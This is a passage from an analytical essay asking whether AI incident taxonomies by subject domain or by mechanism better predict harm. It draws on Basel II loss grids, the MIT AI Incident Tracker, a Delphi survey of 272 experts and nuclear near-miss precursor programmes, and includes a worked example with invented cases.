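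Banks have tried a grid on a large scale. Under the international rules known as Basel II, banks that modelled their own losses from fraud, error and system failure sorted them into eight business lines and seven types of event. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) explains that this makes 56 cells, and that a bank with too little data for a cell could add losses from an external database. According to *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009), many cells typically contained few or no rare, high-impact losses, which matter most for severe risks. The Basel Committee proposed abandoning this approach in 2016. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* quotes the committee's complaints about "inherent complexity" and poor comparability between banks. These complaints concerned the banks' models as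 a whole, so they are only weak evidence against grids.

A grid for AI incidents would have the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository has 24 subdomains and three causal factors with three codes each, which makes 24 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 648 cells. If 1,600 incidents were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 2.5, but real incidents cluster, so many cells would be empty.

A smaller grid of 32 cells could combine the EU's four mandatory risks with yes-or-no codes for information asymmetry, irreversibility and high speed. If an analyst also assumed that each feature multiplies the expected loss by a fixed factor, forecasts would need only seven numbers: a baseline for one domain, an adjustment for each of the other three and an adjustment for each feature. But the forecasts would be wrong if irreversibility mattered more in biology than in cyber.

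Coding each incident on both axes also takes more work and creates more chances for error. If two coders agree on the domain in 90% of cases and on the mechanism in 80%, they will choose the same cell in only about 72%, assuming their disagreements are unrelated. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The AI Risk Repository* that they have not yet tested whether outside users can apply their two taxonomies reliably.

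### A fair test

Whether any of this extra work is worthwhile depends on whether mechanism categories predict something that domain labels miss. A fair comparison would have five steps:

1. **Fix the outcome.** Researchers decide in advance whether to predict severity, time to containment or which safeguard worked. They cannot use relative speed to predict time to containment, because relative speed already includes the response time. They could use the harm's doubling time instead.
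2. **Choose cases without regard to their codes.** The sample should include incidents that stayed small.
3. **Code blind.** Coders read an account that stops before the outcome, and other people score the outcome. Otherwise, a coder who knows that an attack was a disaster may be more inclined to call it fast.
4. **Measure agreement between coders.** Both schemes should face this test, with about the same number of categories in each.
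5. **Predict cases held out from the analysis.** A scheme with enough categories can fit any set of past cases, so what counts is how well it forecasts cases that played no part in building it.

The following eight cases are invented. Each has a severity from 0 to 10.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 8, 9 | 3, 2 |
| Biological | 9, 8 | 2, 3 |

The share of the variance in severity that a grouping explains is

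Σ nₖ(mₖ − m)² / Σ (yᵢ − m)²,

where yᵢ is the severity of case i, m is the overall average, and nₖ and mₖ are the size and average of group k. The overall average is 5.5 and the bottom line comes to 74. Cyber and biological cases both average 5.5, so domain explains nothing. Fast cases average 8.5 and slow ones 2.5, so the top line for speed is 8 × 3² = 72, and speed explains 97% of the variance.

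Moderately unreliable coding can hide most of a strong relationship. If a coder swaps the speed codes of the cyber cases with severities 9 and 3, the "fast" cases average 7 and the "slow" ones 4. The between-group sum of squares falls to 8 × 1.5² = 18, and speed explains only 24% of the variance in severity. This coder would still agree with a perfectly accurate one on six of the eight cases, for a kappa of 0.5, which is higher than clinicians achieved for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials.

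A researcher can simulate a forecast by leaving out each case in turn and predicting its severity from the average severity of the other cases in its group.

| Grouping | Variance explained | Average error for the case left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.4 |
| Domain | 0% | 4.0 |
| Speed, coded correctly | 97% | 0.7 |
| Speed, two codes swapped | 24% | 3.0 |

Here the domain labels do worse than no labels, because each forecast relies on three cases instead of seven. The researcher could also hold out a whole subject. If the speed codes were right, averages from the cyber cases alone would predict every biological case to within half a point. This version of the test favours mechanism and attribute categories, because a domain label gives no forecast for a subject without past cases.

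Eight cases are too few to prove much. There are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four, and only one separates the severe cases from the mild ones. An attribute with no connection to severity would therefore do as well as speed about 3% of the time. If researchers tried ten such attributes, the chance that at least one would do as well is about 25%, so they should name the attribute before they look at the outcomes.

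Domain is better than speed at predicting a different outcome, the safeguard that worked. Suppose responders stopped all four cyber cases by disconnecting infected machines and all four biological cases by isolating patients. Someone who knew only the domain would name the right safeguard every time, while someone who knew only the speed would be right half the time. But if the researchers described both safeguards as "cut contact", all eight cases would have the same safeguard, and knowing the domain would no longer help. The researchers would need to decide in advance how much detail to use in describing both outcomes and mechanisms.

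Speed is also a risk attribute, so a real result like this one would support using attributes to forecast severity. It would provide little evidence about mechanisms in the stricter sense. To test those, coders would have to record the steps that led to each harm.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Tracker is one of the few data sets that researchers could use now to compare how well domain and causal codes predict the severity of harm. It covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. A language model reads the reports and assigns both sets of codes, which come from the MIT repository. The model also rates the severity of 13 types of harm on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains.

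The severity ratings may be too unreliable for this comparison. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently coded ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If the ratings' reliability is about that low, a scheme that explained 64% of the variance in true severity would appear to explain only about 20%.

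The same pilot compared eight language models with the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several did as well as the human baseline on most taxonomies. After the researchers revised their instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the baseline on all five. This result is less impressive than it sounds because they revised the instructions using the same ten incidents and the baseline for severity was so low. Agreed labels are also probably easier to match than another person's first attempt. The researchers plan a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

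Machine coding also makes blind coding harder. If one system reads the whole report and codes both cause and severity, dramatic writing could influence both codes. Researchers could avoid this by having one model code the cause from an account that omits the outcome and another rate the harm.

Better coding would not remove the bias in what people report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that reporting is voluntary and reports vary in quality and detail. About half the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The scale leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The underlying database records allegations of harm or near harm without determining whether they are true, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident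 Database* (2026).

Selective reporting could reverse the result of a test. If journalists covered every fast incident but noticed slow ones only when they were serious, slow harms would look more severe than fast ones in the data, even if most slow harms were trivial.

The five taxonomies in the pilot also lack codes for speed, reversibility and the safeguard that worked, so researchers would have to add these themselves. Some newer sources may help with causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, assigns every case within its scope at least one mechanism from a list by the software-security group OWASP. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, but mandatory reports could supply more. Under a draft of the EU Code, companies were to provide the chain of events and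 a root cause analysis.

Information about safeguards is even scarcer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 measures from 47 documents, classified by aim, method and the risk they address. It records what people have proposed, not what organisations use or how well it works. Even a record of use would have gaps. If companies vet customers for biological risks but never for manipulation, their records cannot show whether vetting would have helped against manipulation.

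### What 272 experts expect

Since past incidents are so limited, researchers have also asked experts for forecasts. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

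Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. They divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

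If the world carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%. These were the five most severe risks in the first scenario:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
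| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The average severities are almost identical, so these labels barely separate the risks at the top of the list. The chance of catastrophe varies more, although most of the intervals overlap. A test of the two schemes would therefore need to specify whether they are meant to predict average harm or the worst outcomes.

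For nearly all the risks, whatever their label, the experts gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. This only slightly weakens the argument that domain labels are needed to decide who is responsible, because the survey treated all governments, regulators and standards bodies as one group. It could not show whether a laboratory inspector or a computer-crime unit should take charge.

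Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts to rate speed and reversibility separately, or to say which safeguards would work, so their results cannot be used to compare subject labels with mechanism categories. A follow-up study could ask half of the experts to forecast harm using only the subject label, and the other half using a description of the mechanism with the subject removed. Researchers could then check both sets of forecasts against later incidents.

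The estimates warrant some caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The severity scale also had to compare very different harms. Its threshold for "catastrophic" equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, and a different exchange rate could change which subjects look most severe. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record to base an estimate on.

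### Too few catastrophes to count

Waiting for more data will not help much with the worst risks. Suppose one category has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another has 2%. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is about 90% for the first and 82% for the second, so a decade without one would be almost no help in deciding which was more dangerous.

Nuclear regulators get around this by studying near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff review the event reports that power plants must file, then use a risk model of the plant to estimate how close each event came to damaging the reactor core. An event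 is generally a "precursor" if it created at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and a "significant" one if the chance was at least one in a thousand. Although the last significant precursor dated from 2002, one NRC summary counted 138 precursors in a decade, which is a workable sample from an industry with very few meltdowns.

Sidhu and colleagues note that no widely adopted system tracks near misses in AI. Scoring them would also be difficult. To score AISI's incident, an analyst would have to guess how often other maintainers would accept the malicious code and how far it would then spread. With invented figures of 5% for acceptance and 10% for then reaching an important system, the score would be 0.5%. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of each plant for such estimates, while AI analysts would mostly rely on judgement.

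Near-miss scores could also make the comparison circular. They come from a causal model of how an event might have got worse, so mechanism categories taken from the same model would predict them well even if the model were wrong. Researchers would have to check the scores against harms that occurred, perhaps starting with small frauds and intrusions, which happen often enough to count.

Historical cases outside AI avoid this problem because their outcomes are known. Researchers could take a few hundred computer worms, disease outbreaks and frauds, code them blind, and see whether subject or speed better predicts the final loss. They would need records of small cases as well as famous ones, and a common scale for deaths and money. The results might not carry over if AI changes how the harm happens. For example, an old fraud in which a gang wrote each letter by hand is a poor guide to how many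 victims a gang can reach with a language model, though it could still help predict whether a one-day delay on payments would stop the loss.
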